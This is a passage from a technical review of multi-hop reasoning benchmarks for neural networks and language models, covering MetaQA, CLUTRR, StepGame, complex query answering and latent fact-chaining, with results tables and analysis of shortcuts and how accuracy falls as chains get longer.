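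They therefore also trained the systems on one question per template, which leaves 161 one-hop, 210 two-hop and 150 three-hop questions. The systems still scored above 90% at every length, but three-hop questions became the hardest again, with scores 5 to 7 points lower than on two-hop questions. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the three-hop systems also trained on the fewest questions.

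By contrast, Madani and colleagues found that with 250 training questions in total, three-hop questions were the easiest to translate and two-hop questions the hardest. They attribute this to three-hop questions varying less in wording, and the template counts support that explanation. They drew equal numbers from each length, so there were about 83 questions per length, or 0.55 per three-hop template and 0.40 per two-hop template.

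The two findings are compatible because T5-small trains on the correct path for each question, which MetaQA supplies, while TransferNet and UniKGQA train only on the answers. As the number of hops grows, more paths can lead to the same answer. UniKGQA's preliminary training also treats the shortest path from the question's entity to the answer as the relevant one. For a three-hop question about the genres of other films by a film's director, the shortest path may be a single hop to that film's own genre. The three-hop questions are therefore easy to understand, and the remaining difficulty seems to be in learning the path from the answers alone.

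(Madani and colleagues report the best of five random draws of training questions, and they tested on a sample, so the perfect scores in the last row are slightly flattering.)

### What else changes with the number of hops

The share of test-set entities that never appear in the training questions falls from 20.6% at one hop to 4.7% at two hops and 0.1% at three. At every length, about two thirds of the test pairs of question entity and answer also occur in training. The supervised embedding in the first table relies on these pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe it as simply remembering them, and it still beat the memory network by 19 points at three hops. Some later researchers avoid one version of this problem by testing language models on fictional knowledge bases, whose facts a model can't already know.

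**Number of answers.** Madani and colleagues note that most MetaQA questions have several answers, and that the number can grow quickly as hops are added. *Query2box* (2020) reports average answer counts for structured queries on general knowledge bases. On FB15k-237, a one-hop test query has 13 answers on average, a two-hop query 131 and a three-hop query 215. On NELL995, the averages are 9, 57 and 65.

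Hits@1 is lenient when a question has many answers, because the top-ranked entity needs to match only one of them. If a question asks who acted in a director's films, a system that finds only two of the director's ten films can still get full marks by naming an actor from one of those two. A three-hop score of 99% therefore doesn't show that a system found every film and person on the way.

Dhingra, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Reasoning over a Virtual Knowledge Base*, found a route that skips a hop. Their system, DrKIT, answers MetaQA questions from Wikipedia passages instead of the knowledge base. It starts from the entity in the question, finds everything mentioned alongside it in the passages, keeps the mentions that best fit the question, and repeats these steps from there.

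In a check of 100 two-hop questions that DrKIT had answered correctly, the intermediate answer was also correct for 83. The other 17 all asked about genre, for example "What are the genres of the films directed by Justin Simien?" For these, DrKIT found the genre on the first hop and copied it over on the second. This is possible because a passage about a film is likely to mention both its director and its genre, so the text can link them in one hop while the knowledge base needs two.

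By Zhang and colleagues' counts, about 15% of the two-hop questions ask for a genre. If 17 of 100 correct answers came from copying, DrKIT probably copied its answers to nearly all the genre questions.

The three-hop questions may contain an even shorter route. For example, one question is "What types are the films starred by actors in Jack Reacher?" A system could answer with the genre of *Jack Reacher* itself, which is one hop away. At least one of its actors has probably made another film in the same genre, and one right answer is enough for Hits@1. About a third of the three-hop questions have a genre or language as the answer, and this guess would often be right for them. Dhingra and colleagues looked only at two-hop questions, so it is unknown how often systems use this route.

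DrKIT's scores on MetaQA rise with chain length, from 84.4% at one hop to 86.0% at two and 87.6% at three. Dhingra and colleagues also tested it on chains from Wikidata, written as a name and a list of relations, such as "Helene Gayle, employer, founded by, ?" There its score fell from 83.4% at one hop to 46.9% at two and 24.4% at three.

DrKIT has almost the same one-hop score on both tests, but its accuracy rises with the number of hops on MetaQA and falls by more than two thirds on the Wikidata queries. Those queries state the path explicitly, so understanding the question isn't the difficulty. But they have many more relations than MetaQA, and their test articles are separate from the training articles, so DrKIT has to handle unseen documents and entities. If errors were independent and each hop were as accurate as the first, accuracy would be 69.6% on two hops and 58.0% on three, so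 later hops must also be harder than the first, or errors must multiply in some other way.

DrKIT normally limits its candidates to mentions that occur in the same passage as the current entity. Without this restriction, its one-hop score on MetaQA stayed at 84.5%, but its two-hop score dropped to 54.8% and its three-hop score to 48.8%. Dhingra and colleagues explain that the restriction keeps the search on reasonable paths and stops it from growing explosively.

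### When some of the links are missing

The systems in the tables above had a knowledge base with every fact that the questions needed. Real knowledge bases have gaps, and many tests require systems to answer multi-hop queries by predicting the missing facts. These queries are structured, so systems don't have to interpret natural language. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query for the location of the baseball team that Aaron Judge plays for. If the knowledge base lacks the fact that Judge plays for the Yankees, a system has to infer it from similar players and teams, or guess the location in some other way.

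Test makers create the gaps by hiding facts, then keep the queries that have at least one answer the remaining facts can't reach. A three-hop query in such a test may need fewer than three predictions, because some of the facts on the path to an answer may not be hidden. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measures how many predictions each answer requires by counting the hidden facts on the path that has the fewest.

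| Knowledge base and chain length | One link missing | Two missing | Three missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, two hops | 98.1% | 1.9% | |
| FB15k-237, three hops | 97.2% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| NELL995, two hops | 97.6% | 2.4% | |
| NELL995, three hops | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.1% |

For nearly all the "multi-hop" answers, a system needs to predict only one link and can look up the rest. Simple arithmetic gives almost the same result. The test set of FB15k-237 hides 20,438 of 310,079 facts, or 6.6%. If each link of a three-hop chain had an independent 6.6% chance of being hidden, then among chains with at least one hidden link, 93.3% would have exactly one, 6.6% would have two and 0.15% would have all three. The measured share with exactly one is even higher, probably because an answer often has several paths and Gregucci and colleagues count the easiest.

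The usual metric in these tests is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Each correct answer scores the reciprocal of its rank, so an answer in second place scores a half, and the average is multiplied by 100. The scoring ranks each correct answer after removing the others from the list, so a model has to rank all of them well to score highly. This is stricter than Hits@1 on MetaQA, where a model needs to put only one correct answer first, even if it is the easiest.

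On three-hop queries over FB15k-237, QTO had an overall MRR of 15.6. Its MRR was 15.8 for answers with one missing link, so the overall score almost entirely reflected answers that required predicting only one link. The MRR fell to 4.5 for answers with two missing links and 5.0 for those with three, though the last figure is based on very few answers. The six other systems that Gregucci and colleagues tested show the same pattern.

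They also changed an older system, CQD, to give every known fact the highest possible score. This change alone raised its MRR on three-hop queries over NELL995 from 13.4 to 17.8, and the modified system beat more elaborate ones on most query types. Much of the apparent progress on these tests could therefore come from memorizing known facts better.

Gregucci and colleagues then built harder versions of the tests, with 10,000 pairs of query and answer for each possible number of missing links, and added chains of four hops. These are QTO's scores on the harder version of NELL995:

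| Chain length | One link missing | Two missing | Three missing | Four missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 60.3 | | | |
| Two hops | 25.9 | 7.7 | | |
| Three hops | 42.1 | 15.3 | 5.2 | |
| Four hops | 54.4 | 29.1 | 12.4 | 4.9 |

Scores fall at every chain length as more links go missing. They rise from two hops to four when the number of missing links is the same. A four-hop chain with one missing link scores 54.4, while a two-hop chain with both links missing scores 7.7. In these tests, the number of facts to predict matters much more than the number of hops. Scores may rise with length because a longer chain offers more routes to the same answer, so an error on one route does less harm.

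Known links can still make a question harder, though. With one link missing, scores are much lower on a two-hop chain than on a one-hop query (25.9 against 60.3). One reason may be the number of intermediate entities. Gregucci and colleagues found that CQD's scores drop as more known entities fit the intermediate positions, because some of these entities lead away from the answer. The growing number of candidates also caused problems for the memory network on MetaQA.

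When all links are missing, QTO's score falls from 60.3 at one hop to 7.7 at two, and then only to 5.2 and 4.9, so the loss per hop is far from constant. ICEWS18+H, a test in which systems see earlier political events and have to predict later ones, gives a similar curve at a lower level. QTO's all-missing scores on it are 16.6, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.7.

Brunink and colleagues' results suggest why the curve flattens. They compared the learned systems with a method that does no training at all. For the Aaron Judge query it works as follows:

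1. It drops Judge from the query and counts, for each place, how many paths of the form "someone plays for a team, which is located here" lead to it.
2. If two places tie, it counts only how often each place appears as a location.
3. If they still tie, it takes the one with more incoming facts of any kind.

The method gives the same ranking for Judge as for every other baseball player. It amounts to guessing popular answers, and it provides a chance level that these tests otherwise lack.

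On the harder version of FB15k-237, this guessing method gets an MRR of 31.5 at one hop, 4.0 at two and 3.9 at three. QTO gets 46.7, 4.9 and 3.7, so by three hops it has no advantage over a method that ignores which entity the query is about. These averages over whole queries are close to the all-missing scores, presumably because the easier answers belong to a small number of queries. Much of the steep drop after one hop also appears in the guessing method. One-hop queries are easier to guess, partly because Gregucci and colleagues kept the original one-hop set and rebalanced only the longer ones.

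On the harder NELL995, QTO keeps a lead at three hops, 8.0 against 5.2. On ICEWS18+H, every system scores within about a point of the guessing method at three hops, and some score below it.

Brunink and colleagues attribute the weak results on longer chains to errors that accumulate in the learned systems. This may be right, but scores this close to the guessing level have little room to fall, so they can't show much about how errors accumulate. The learned systems are doing more than counting popular answers, however, because their top answers overlap little with those of the guessing method, and merging the two sets consistently improved the scores.

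## Training on short chains and testing on longer ones

A network can do well at the chain lengths it trained on by memorising answers instead of learning a step that it can repeat. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tests networks on short stories that imply a family relation. Its rules allow 58 different sequences of two relations, such as a father's sister, and 236 sequences of three, so a table of only 294 answers would cover every question of either length. With 5,000 training stories per length, each sequence of three would appear about twenty times.

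The table doesn't work on a story with four links. The number of sequences grows about fourfold from two links to three, and at that rate would reach roughly four million at ten links. A network that had learned to combine relations two at a time would need only CLUTRR's 16 basic rules for a story of any length.

### Family stories of up to ten links

CLUTRR's program builds each story from a randomly generated family. It picks a relation between two members, replaces it with two others that together imply it, then replaces one of those with two more, and continues until it has enough facts. Crowdworkers turned sets of one, two or three facts into short texts, which the program joins to make longer stories. The answer is one of 22 relations.

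In one three-link story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. Frank phones his brother Boyd, and Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. The question is how Jim is related to Brett.

1. Frank is Brett's son.
2. Boyd is Frank's brother, and a child's sibling is also a child, so Boyd is Brett's son.
3. Jim is Boyd's son, and a child's child is a grandchild, so Jim is Brett's grandson.

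Starting from the other end doesn't work. Boyd is Frank's brother and Jim is Boyd's son, so Jim is Frank's nephew, but none of the 16 rules covers a son's nephew. A system has to know the rules and also choose which two links to combine.

Crowdworkers with a time limit answered 85% of two-link questions correctly and 41% of six-link questions. Trained annotators with unlimited time answered every question correctly.

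Sinha and colleagues trained several systems on stories with two and three links and tested them on up to ten. They kept some wordings and some three-link sequences out of training. Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories*, used the same data and give the accuracy (%) at each length:

| System | Input | 2 links | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
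| BiLSTM | story text | 50 | 53 | 36 | 29 | 23 | 28 |
| MAC | story text | 47 | 63 | 40 | 34 | 28 | 33 |
| Graph attention network | graph of relations | 100 | 95 | 81 | 52 | 35 | 33 |
| LSTM | list of relations | 100 | 96 | 95 | 86 | 73 | 60 |

BiLSTM reads the words in both directions, and MAC goes over the story several times. The graph attention network receives a graph with people as nodes and the stated relations as labelled, directed edges, and it repeatedly updates each person's vector using their neighbours' vectors. The LSTM in the last row receives the same relations one at a time, in chain order.

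Sinha and colleagues found that the graph network was nearly perfect on three-link sequences it had never seen, so it had not simply memorised whole sequences. At ten links, however, it did no better than MAC. Its design may explain part of the drop. Their version updates its vectors three times, so information can travel only three links. The vectors of the two people in the question therefore cover at most six links of a ten-link chain, and the rest can affect the answer only through a summary of the whole story. An LSTM can process relations one after another, however long the list, which may be why its accuracy falls less. Li and Minervini caution that the LSTM is very sensitive to the order of the facts.

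The text models get about half the questions wrong even at two links. When Sinha and colleagues used the same wordings in training and testing, the text models came close to the graph network, so most of the gap comes from the text models' difficulty with unfamiliar wording.

Their accuracy also levels off at around 30% on long stories, well above the 5% from guessing among 22 relations. The models may be using cues such as gender, since knowing that a person is a woman rules out half the relations. In a separate experiment on short stories, Sinha and colleagues added facts unnecessary for the answer, and one BiLSTM improved from 58% to 70%. They suggest that the extra sentences revealed people's genders.

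Adding four-link stories to the training set helped some networks far more than others. With a different method of choosing the final version of each network, Li and Minervini's GRU, a relative of the LSTM, rose from 62% to 92% on ten-link stories, while the graph attention network rose only from 39% to 46%. Training on one more length may make a general rule easier to learn than a table, but only for a network that can apply the rule repeatedly.

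Systems designed to learn explicit rules lose less accuracy on longer chains. *R5* (2022) lists results for CTP, a theorem prover that learns its own rules. After training on two and three links, one version of CTP fell from 99% at four links to 90% at ten, while a GRU fell from 92% to 65%, even though researchers had tuned the GRU's settings on long stories. In *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024), a graph network called EpiGNN fell from 96% to 85%. The same paper reports 75% for the ordinary LSTM at ten links, compared with 60% in the table above, so differences of about ten points between systems from different papers may mean little.

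Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, built a layer that answers every story of five to ten links correctly when given the true relations. The layer keeps a record for every pair of people. To update the record for two people, it goes through every third person and checks whether the first person's link to the third combines with the third person's link to the second to form a relation. Each pass can join two routes found in the previous one, so four passes are enough for ten links.

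The layer passes on only yes-or-no results. In Mohsenvand's account, ordinary attention fails on larger inputs partly because it spreads its weight over more candidates, much like the blurred weights that can hurt Neural LP on long grid rules. Small errors in a graded state can also build up from one pass to the next. The design takes a lot of computation, since the work in each pass grows with the cube of the number of people.

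On a simpler task, deciding whether one person is another's ancestor, Mohsenvand's layer was trained on contexts of at most 16 statements and answered every question correctly in contexts of 1,000. Because the trained layer amounts to a finite table, two finite checks on its weights can also prove that it is right at every size, which no set of test stories could do. The proof assumes that the family graph has no cycles and that the facts are read correctly. All 23 trained layers that learned the task passed both checks.

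### Reading the story and following the chain

Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, use small language models to extract the family facts and a graph network to predict a relation from them. Each language model then receives the prediction as a hint for its final answer. The graph network was trained on CLUTRR chains of two to four links, and the test chains had up to ten.

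The graph network answered 60.7% of all test questions correctly when given the true facts, and 24.9% when given facts that Gemma 3 4B had extracted. The language models found about 71% of the facts in a story on average. If they found each fact independently at that rate, they would find every fact in a two-link chain half the time and every fact in a ten-link chain 3% of the time.

Accuracy fell sharply beyond four links, but with extracted facts it was also very low at two links, where most models scored around 5% or less. Missing facts alone can't explain the low accuracy on such short chains, since longer chains need more facts.

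The hints helped, but not as much as they could have. Gemma 3 4B improved from 13.5% to 19.8%, although copying the hint every time would have given it 24.9%. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 16.1% to 20.3%. Even with the correct answer as a hint, the two models got only 59% and 63%, respectively. Kelesis and colleagues note that Llama's accuracy with perfect hints held steady or rose towards ten links, and take this partly as a sign that the graph network can handle long chains. But a perfect hint is the correct answer, so accuracy with perfect hints doesn't measure chaining.

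Reading also limits accuracy when Mohsenvand attaches the pair layer to a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. On CLUTRR's texts, the language model scored 33.3% alone and 64.6% with the layer, compared with 57.6% to 61.9% for GPT-4o and 73.2% for the best frontier reasoning model. The layer makes no mistakes on long stories when it receives the true relations, so most of the remaining errors must come from reading the text.

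Some errors may also come from CLUTRR's conventions. One rule treats the grandmother of a person's child as that person's mother, although she could be their mother-in-law. A model that answers from general knowledge may not follow this rule.

### StepGame: adding up directions

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) replaces the family rules with addition. Each sentence of a story gives the position of one object relative to another, and the question asks for the relative position of two of the objects. The nine possible answers are the eight compass directions and "overlap". The program shuffles the sentences, so a system has to find the chain before it can follow it.

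For example, O is to the upper right of E, Q is to the right of O, M is to the lower right of Q, W is to the lower right of M, and X is above E. Where is W relative to E? If E is at (0,0), then O is at (1,1), Q at (2,1), M at (3,0) and W at (4,−1), so W is to the lower right of E.

The answer depends only on the signs of the two coordinates, so some mistakes do not change it. If a system misread the first sentence as "O is to the right of E", it would put W at (4,−2) and still answer correctly.

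This story has five sentences, but its question needs only four steps. StepGame labels each question by the number of sentences in the basic chain, *k*, but picks the two objects in the question at random. A ten-sentence chain has 55 possible pairs of objects. They are four steps apart on average, and only one pair is ten steps apart. A score on "10-hop" questions therefore mostly measures how well a system handles shorter paths among ten sentences.

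Shi and colleagues' system, TP-MANN, stores facts in a memory and updates the memory several times with the same weights. They trained it on stories with *k* from 1 to 5. Its accuracy was 86% at *k* = 1, 60% at 2, 31% at 5 and 21% at 10. These results are weak evidence about extrapolation because most of the drop happened within the training lengths, and the test stories contained distractors that the training stories did not.

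More memory updates helped most on long stories, but the system needed fewer updates than the story had sentences. Shi and colleagues suggest that it may carry out several steps in parallel. A simpler explanation is that most questions need fewer than *k* steps.

In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) checked StepGame's 214 sentence templates and found errors in 14. For example, one template for "A is below B" put B at the bottom of A. In the version without distractors, 7.6% of one-sentence stories and 54.3% of ten-sentence stories contained at least one faulty sentence. If each sentence were independently faulty at the one-sentence rate, 54.8% of ten-sentence stories would contain a faulty sentence, so errors in the data itself accumulated with story length.

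The errors affected scores less than these figures suggest. Before the correction, a system by Yang, Ishay and Lee, in which GPT-3 translated sentences for a logic program, scored 92.6% at *k* = 1 and 88.3% at *k* = 10. On the corrected data, Li and colleagues' version made two mistakes in 1,000 questions. Many faulty sentences evidently lay off the path or didn't change the final direction. A network trained on StepGame could also learn most of the faulty wordings with the meanings the data gave them, so the errors are unlikely to explain much of TP-MANN's fall to 21%.

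**Language models on the corrected version.** Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 with plain prompts and with a method that first searches for the chain of objects and then writes out their coordinates. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, compared answers from the story's text with answers from a grid. A language model extracts the relations, an ordinary program places the objects on the grid, and the language model reads the answer from it. These are the accuracies (%) by number of sentences:

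| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 100 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| GPT-4, chain search and written steps | | | 85 | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Qwen3-32B, from text | 94 | 78 | 72 | 65 | 63 | 50 |
| Qwen3-32B, from grid | 92 | 90 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 78 |
| GPT-5.1, from text | 99 | 92 | 85 | 79 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-5.1, from grid | 92 | 92 | 88 | 86 | 92 | 84 |

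GPT-4's scores with written steps come from only 20 questions per length, so each question is worth five points, but the 70-point gap at ten sentences is far too large to be chance. With the grid, the program does all the adding, and GPT-5.1 loses only 8 points between one sentence and ten, compared with 41 from text. Extraction errors make the grid slightly worse than text on single sentences. The small drop with the grid shows that GPT-5.1 can read the sentences, and that most of its decline from text comes from finding and following the chain.

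In *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), training small language models on single steps didn't teach them to chain those steps. Models trained on one-hop direction questions scored 12.7% to 14.9% on StepGame, while the untrained model scored 14.2%. Training on a table of how pairs of directions combine raised the score to 18.4%.

The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 11.1%, or one in nine, but always giving the same answer can score slightly higher. Longer paths more often end on a diagonal, so always answering "upper right" would be correct about 15% of the time for objects four steps apart and about 13% over all ten lengths. The one-hop models did no better than that.

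### Counting words and checking for odd lengths

A system can also pass a length-extrapolation test without following any links if the test's long chains have a simple shape. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, describes two ways this can happen in family chains.

Suppose every link in a chain goes up the family tree: Bob is Alice's parent, Carol is Bob's parent, and Dan is Carol's parent. The word "parent" appears three times, so Dan is Alice's great-grandparent. A system that only counts "parent" would answer correctly at any chain length, so its accuracy curve would be flat.

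Chen prevents this by making each chain go up and then down. A step to a parent counts +1 and a step to a child counts −1. The total determines the relation, with 0 for a sibling, 1 for a parent and 2 for a grandparent. If Carol is the parent of both Alice and Eve, the path from Alice to Eve goes up once and down once, so the total is 0 and they are siblings.

This leaves a subtler shortcut. A chain of *K* links with *u* steps up has *K* − *u* steps down, so its total is

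*u* − (*K* − *u*) = 2*u* − *K*

The total is even when *K* is even and odd when *K* is odd, because 2*u* is always even. A two-link chain can give −2, 0 or 2, but never 1, so a system asked whether Eve is Alice's parent can answer no from the number of links alone.

Chen's questions ask whether a stated relation is correct. If half the statements are true and half the false ones have the wrong parity, a system that checks only parity scores 75% at every length. Chen therefore uses false statements with the right parity, such as "grandparent" when the answer is "sibling".

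The task is still simpler than CLUTRR. Going up two generations and down two gives a total of 0, so cousins count as siblings. The order of the links doesn't affect the total, and order hardly matters on the 16 by 16 grid either.

### Transformers that repeat a layer

Chen designed these chains to test a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that can do more internal work on harder questions. It applies one block repeatedly with the same weights instead of having a fixed number of layers, and the user sets the number of repetitions, or internal steps. The network writes no intermediate text, and its training rewards only the answer after the last step.

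The clearest results come from a test of whether a path exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Each point can exchange information only with its direct neighbours, so finding an eight-hop path takes at least eight internal steps. After training on one to five hops, the repeated block answered every question of up to eight hops correctly, provided it had enough steps. With one step too few, its accuracy dropped to 50%, which is chance level. An ordinary transformer scored 77% at six hops and fell to chance by eight. At ten hops the repeated block was also at chance, although a wider version reached 84%.

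The benefit was much smaller on family chains written as shuffled sentences. The network was trained on chains of two to five links. At five links, its accuracy rose from 69.8% with one internal step to 81.7% with twelve. With enough steps, it reached at least 66% at six and seven links, but its accuracy was close to chance at nine. Adding steps beyond the twelve used in training did not affect accuracy.

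Errors that accumulate from hop to hop, Chen's explanation for the decline, account for only part of it. After allowing for guessing, 81.7% at five links implies a per-step accuracy of about 0.91, which would give a score of about 72% at nine links. The network's performance drops faster than that, so each step must become less reliable once the chain is longer than those in training. Averaged over all the longer chains, the network scored 60%, and an ordinary transformer with about four times as many weights did as well or slightly better.

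Chen also tried rewarding the network for a correct answer after every internal step, a common way to train such systems. On the path test, the network scored 65% to 70% on twelve-hop questions after a single step, when information could have travelled at most one hop. It must have used some statistical cue, which Chen suggests was the density of the links. On ten-hop questions, networks trained this way did no better than guessing, however many steps they took, while those rewarded only for the final answer scored 84%.

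## Combining facts without written steps

Chen's repeated block can take extra internal steps when a question is longer, but an ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, so without written reasoning the whole chain has to fit into them. Detkov and colleagues measured how long a chain fits by testing 15 open models (0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights) with written reasoning switched off.

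### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Half of their test, ImplicitHop, consists of chains of one to six real facts from Wikidata, with 200 chains of each length. The relations all have a single answer, such as a film's director or a person's birth year, so a hop never branches as it does on MetaQA. A model has the facts in the prompt under invented names, only in its memory, or in the prompt under their real names, so that it can use both the prompt and its memory.

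These are the accuracies (%) of the three main models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron:

| Where the facts are | 2 hops | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, invented names (Kimi only) | 100 | 99 | 81 | 58 | 29 |
| Prompt, invented names (all three) | 100 | 94 or more | | | 4–29 |
| Memory only | 37–64 | | 12 or less | 12 or less | 2–6 |
| Prompt and memory, real names | | | | | 36–71 |

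With the facts in the prompt, Kimi's accuracy hardly changes up to three hops, then falls faster with each extra hop. It keeps 82% of its score from three hops to four, 72% from four to five and 50% from five to six. If every hop carried the same risk of error, a model that scored 99% at three hops would score 98% at six. DeepSeek falls to chance level at five hops and Nemotron at six.

When models answer from memory, accuracy starts to fall at the second hop. The models correctly answer a separate question about each fact in these chains, so the 36 to 63 points they lose at two hops come from combining the facts. The way chains are selected probably raises accuracy on the longer ones, because a six-hop chain stays in the test only if the model answers all six separate questions correctly, which is more likely for famous people and places.

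Real names in the prompt help a lot at six hops, but some of the gain may not come from chaining. The prompt contains seventeen possible endings, and a model that associates *Jaws* with twentieth-century America can rule out several of them without following a link. The test's filter against direct Wikidata links doesn't catch loose associations like this one.

Small models can fail at two-hop questions even when the prompt contains the facts. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights on one or two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model then read three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years gets 33%. Only the 8-billion-weight transformers did better, at about 50%, meaning they solved about a quarter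 of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

These were base models, trained only to continue text. Kimi, DeepSeek and Nemotron all score 100% on two-hop questions from the prompt, so the skill must appear with greater size, further training or both. Allen-Zhu recommends putting reasoning examples into the training text early, because later training tends to sharpen existing skills instead of adding new ones.

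### Random graphs and the rising chance level

The other half of ImplicitHop uses the random networks of 50 to 60 points, which the model reads as a list of links. The model may be asked to name a point exactly *k* hops from the start, say whether a given point is at that distance, count the points at that distance, or list them all.

| Accuracy (%) | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this point *k* hops away? | 93–100 | | 49–56 |
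| Count the points | 43–69 | 16 or less | 16 or less |
| List every point | 71–100 | 12 or less | 12 or less |
| Name one point | 99–100 | 9–40 | 12–24 |
| Name one point, by blind guess (estimate) | 5 | 14 | 25 |

The last row extends the earlier estimate for a network of 55 points to three hops. Any two points have a 5.6% chance of a direct link, so each of the remaining 44 or so points has roughly a one-in-three chance of a link to at least one of the 8 points two hops from the start. About 14 points are therefore three hops from the start.

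The naming scores look even worse against this baseline. At three hops, no model in the range beats random guessing. At two hops, the best score, 40%, is what a model would get by finding a correct point 30% of the time and guessing otherwise. The lowest score, 9%, is below the guessing baseline, so that model was probably not guessing at random. It may have often named points at the wrong distance, such as direct neighbours.

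The same models answer every two-hop Wikidata question correctly from the prompt, so two hops alone can't be too many for them. The graph question is harder in several ways. A Wikidata question names the relation for each hop, and each relation leads to one entity. On the graph, the model has to choose a neighbour itself, look for it on both sides of every link in the list, and avoid points that are also direct neighbours of the start. The question also comes after the list, so the model reads all the links before it reaches the starting point.

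### Well-known facts and newly taught ones

Some models from 2025 and 2026 are better at combining facts from memory. In one set of questions, every chain passes through a number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which a famous person died. The number then identifies something else, such as the US state that joined the Union in that position or the winner of a prize in that year, which can lead to a further fact. The steps are largely unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have seen the combination in training. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

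| Accuracy (%) | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro's score had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as from two to three, it would have been 19%.

(Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the scoring counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning is still possible, but it should have helped at four hops too.)

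Filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro somewhat. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Models did better when they had to recall several numbers and add them up than when they had to follow a chain with the same number of facts. They can look up the numbers in a sum at the same time, but they have to look up the facts in a chain in order.

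GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, goes further by varying the number of steps in a chain. In one group of questions, the answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of an inventor who has an airport named after them. The question can name the city that the airport serves or start further back, and each version adds one step to the same chain. The models had to answer immediately, 20 or 50 times per version.

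| The question starts from | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city with the airport | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The river that the city lies on | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on that river | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| A person born in that other city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The person in the last row is Albert Einstein, whose birthplace is an easy fact for any large model. Astra still scored 42 points lower when this step was added, so the extra step, rather than the difficulty of the fact, seems to have caused the drop. But this is a single chain, and repeating its question doesn't test the model on a new one. The small difference between four and five steps could be due to chance.

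A model can also recall two facts perfectly and never combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, to teach invented facts to Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. For example, the facts might be that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The question is then where Russ's spouse was born.

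There were 693 such chains. For 450 of them, training included the two-hop question with its answer, so the models had plenty of examples of the task. For the other 243, training included only the separate facts. The models recalled these facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they were at chance level when they had to answer directly. The two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city picked at random from the other answers.

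The models succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They also succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge. For example, a model that learns that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python can often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against treating the models' failures as a general limit, because fine-tuning on invented facts differs from how large models normally learn. They also warn that success on real facts may come from memorised answers.

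### Why each hop needs its own layers

Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have produced. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) illustrates the consequence with the question "Who is married to the performer of *Imagine*?" Early layers find the performer, John Lennon, and later layers have to find his wife, Yoko Ono. If the network stores the fact about the marriage only in its early layers, it cannot use that fact, because those layers have already run by the time it identifies Lennon.

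Balesni and colleagues point out that if each fact were stored in one random layer, two facts would be in the right order half of the time. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1/*k*! for *k* facts, which is 17% for three and 4% for four. ImplicitHop's scores from memory (37% to 64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more) and Gemini 3 Pro's scores roughly follow this pattern. Where the scores are higher than these probabilities, the network may store some facts in more than one place.

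The resemblance isn't proof, and Balesni and colleagues found that storing the facts in the right order of layers isn't enough. They trained only the early layers of Llama 3 8B on the first facts and only its middle layers on the second facts, but the model still combined them at about chance level. Rewarding it for having the intermediate person's name ready partway through the network didn't work either. One possible reason is that the model learned the second fact from questions that contain Hay's name, and it may represent a "Hay" it has retrieved internally differently from a "Hay" it reads. *Hopping Too Late* also found that a model often retrieves the intermediate entity but doesn't use it in its higher layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) counts this among the established results on two-hop questions.

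The order of the lookups is clearer in small networks trained from scratch. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's design on invented people and relations such as "instructor" and "teacher". In a network that had mastered four-hop questions, they replaced the internal state at one layer with the state from a question that had a different person at one hop. Changing the first person mattered most in the first layer, changing the second mattered mainly in the second and third, and changing people at later hops mattered in deeper layers.

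Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers must grow with the number of hops. For some sets of relations, and if the network's attention doesn't depend on the starting person, a network needs at least

*k* / (8*pdH*)

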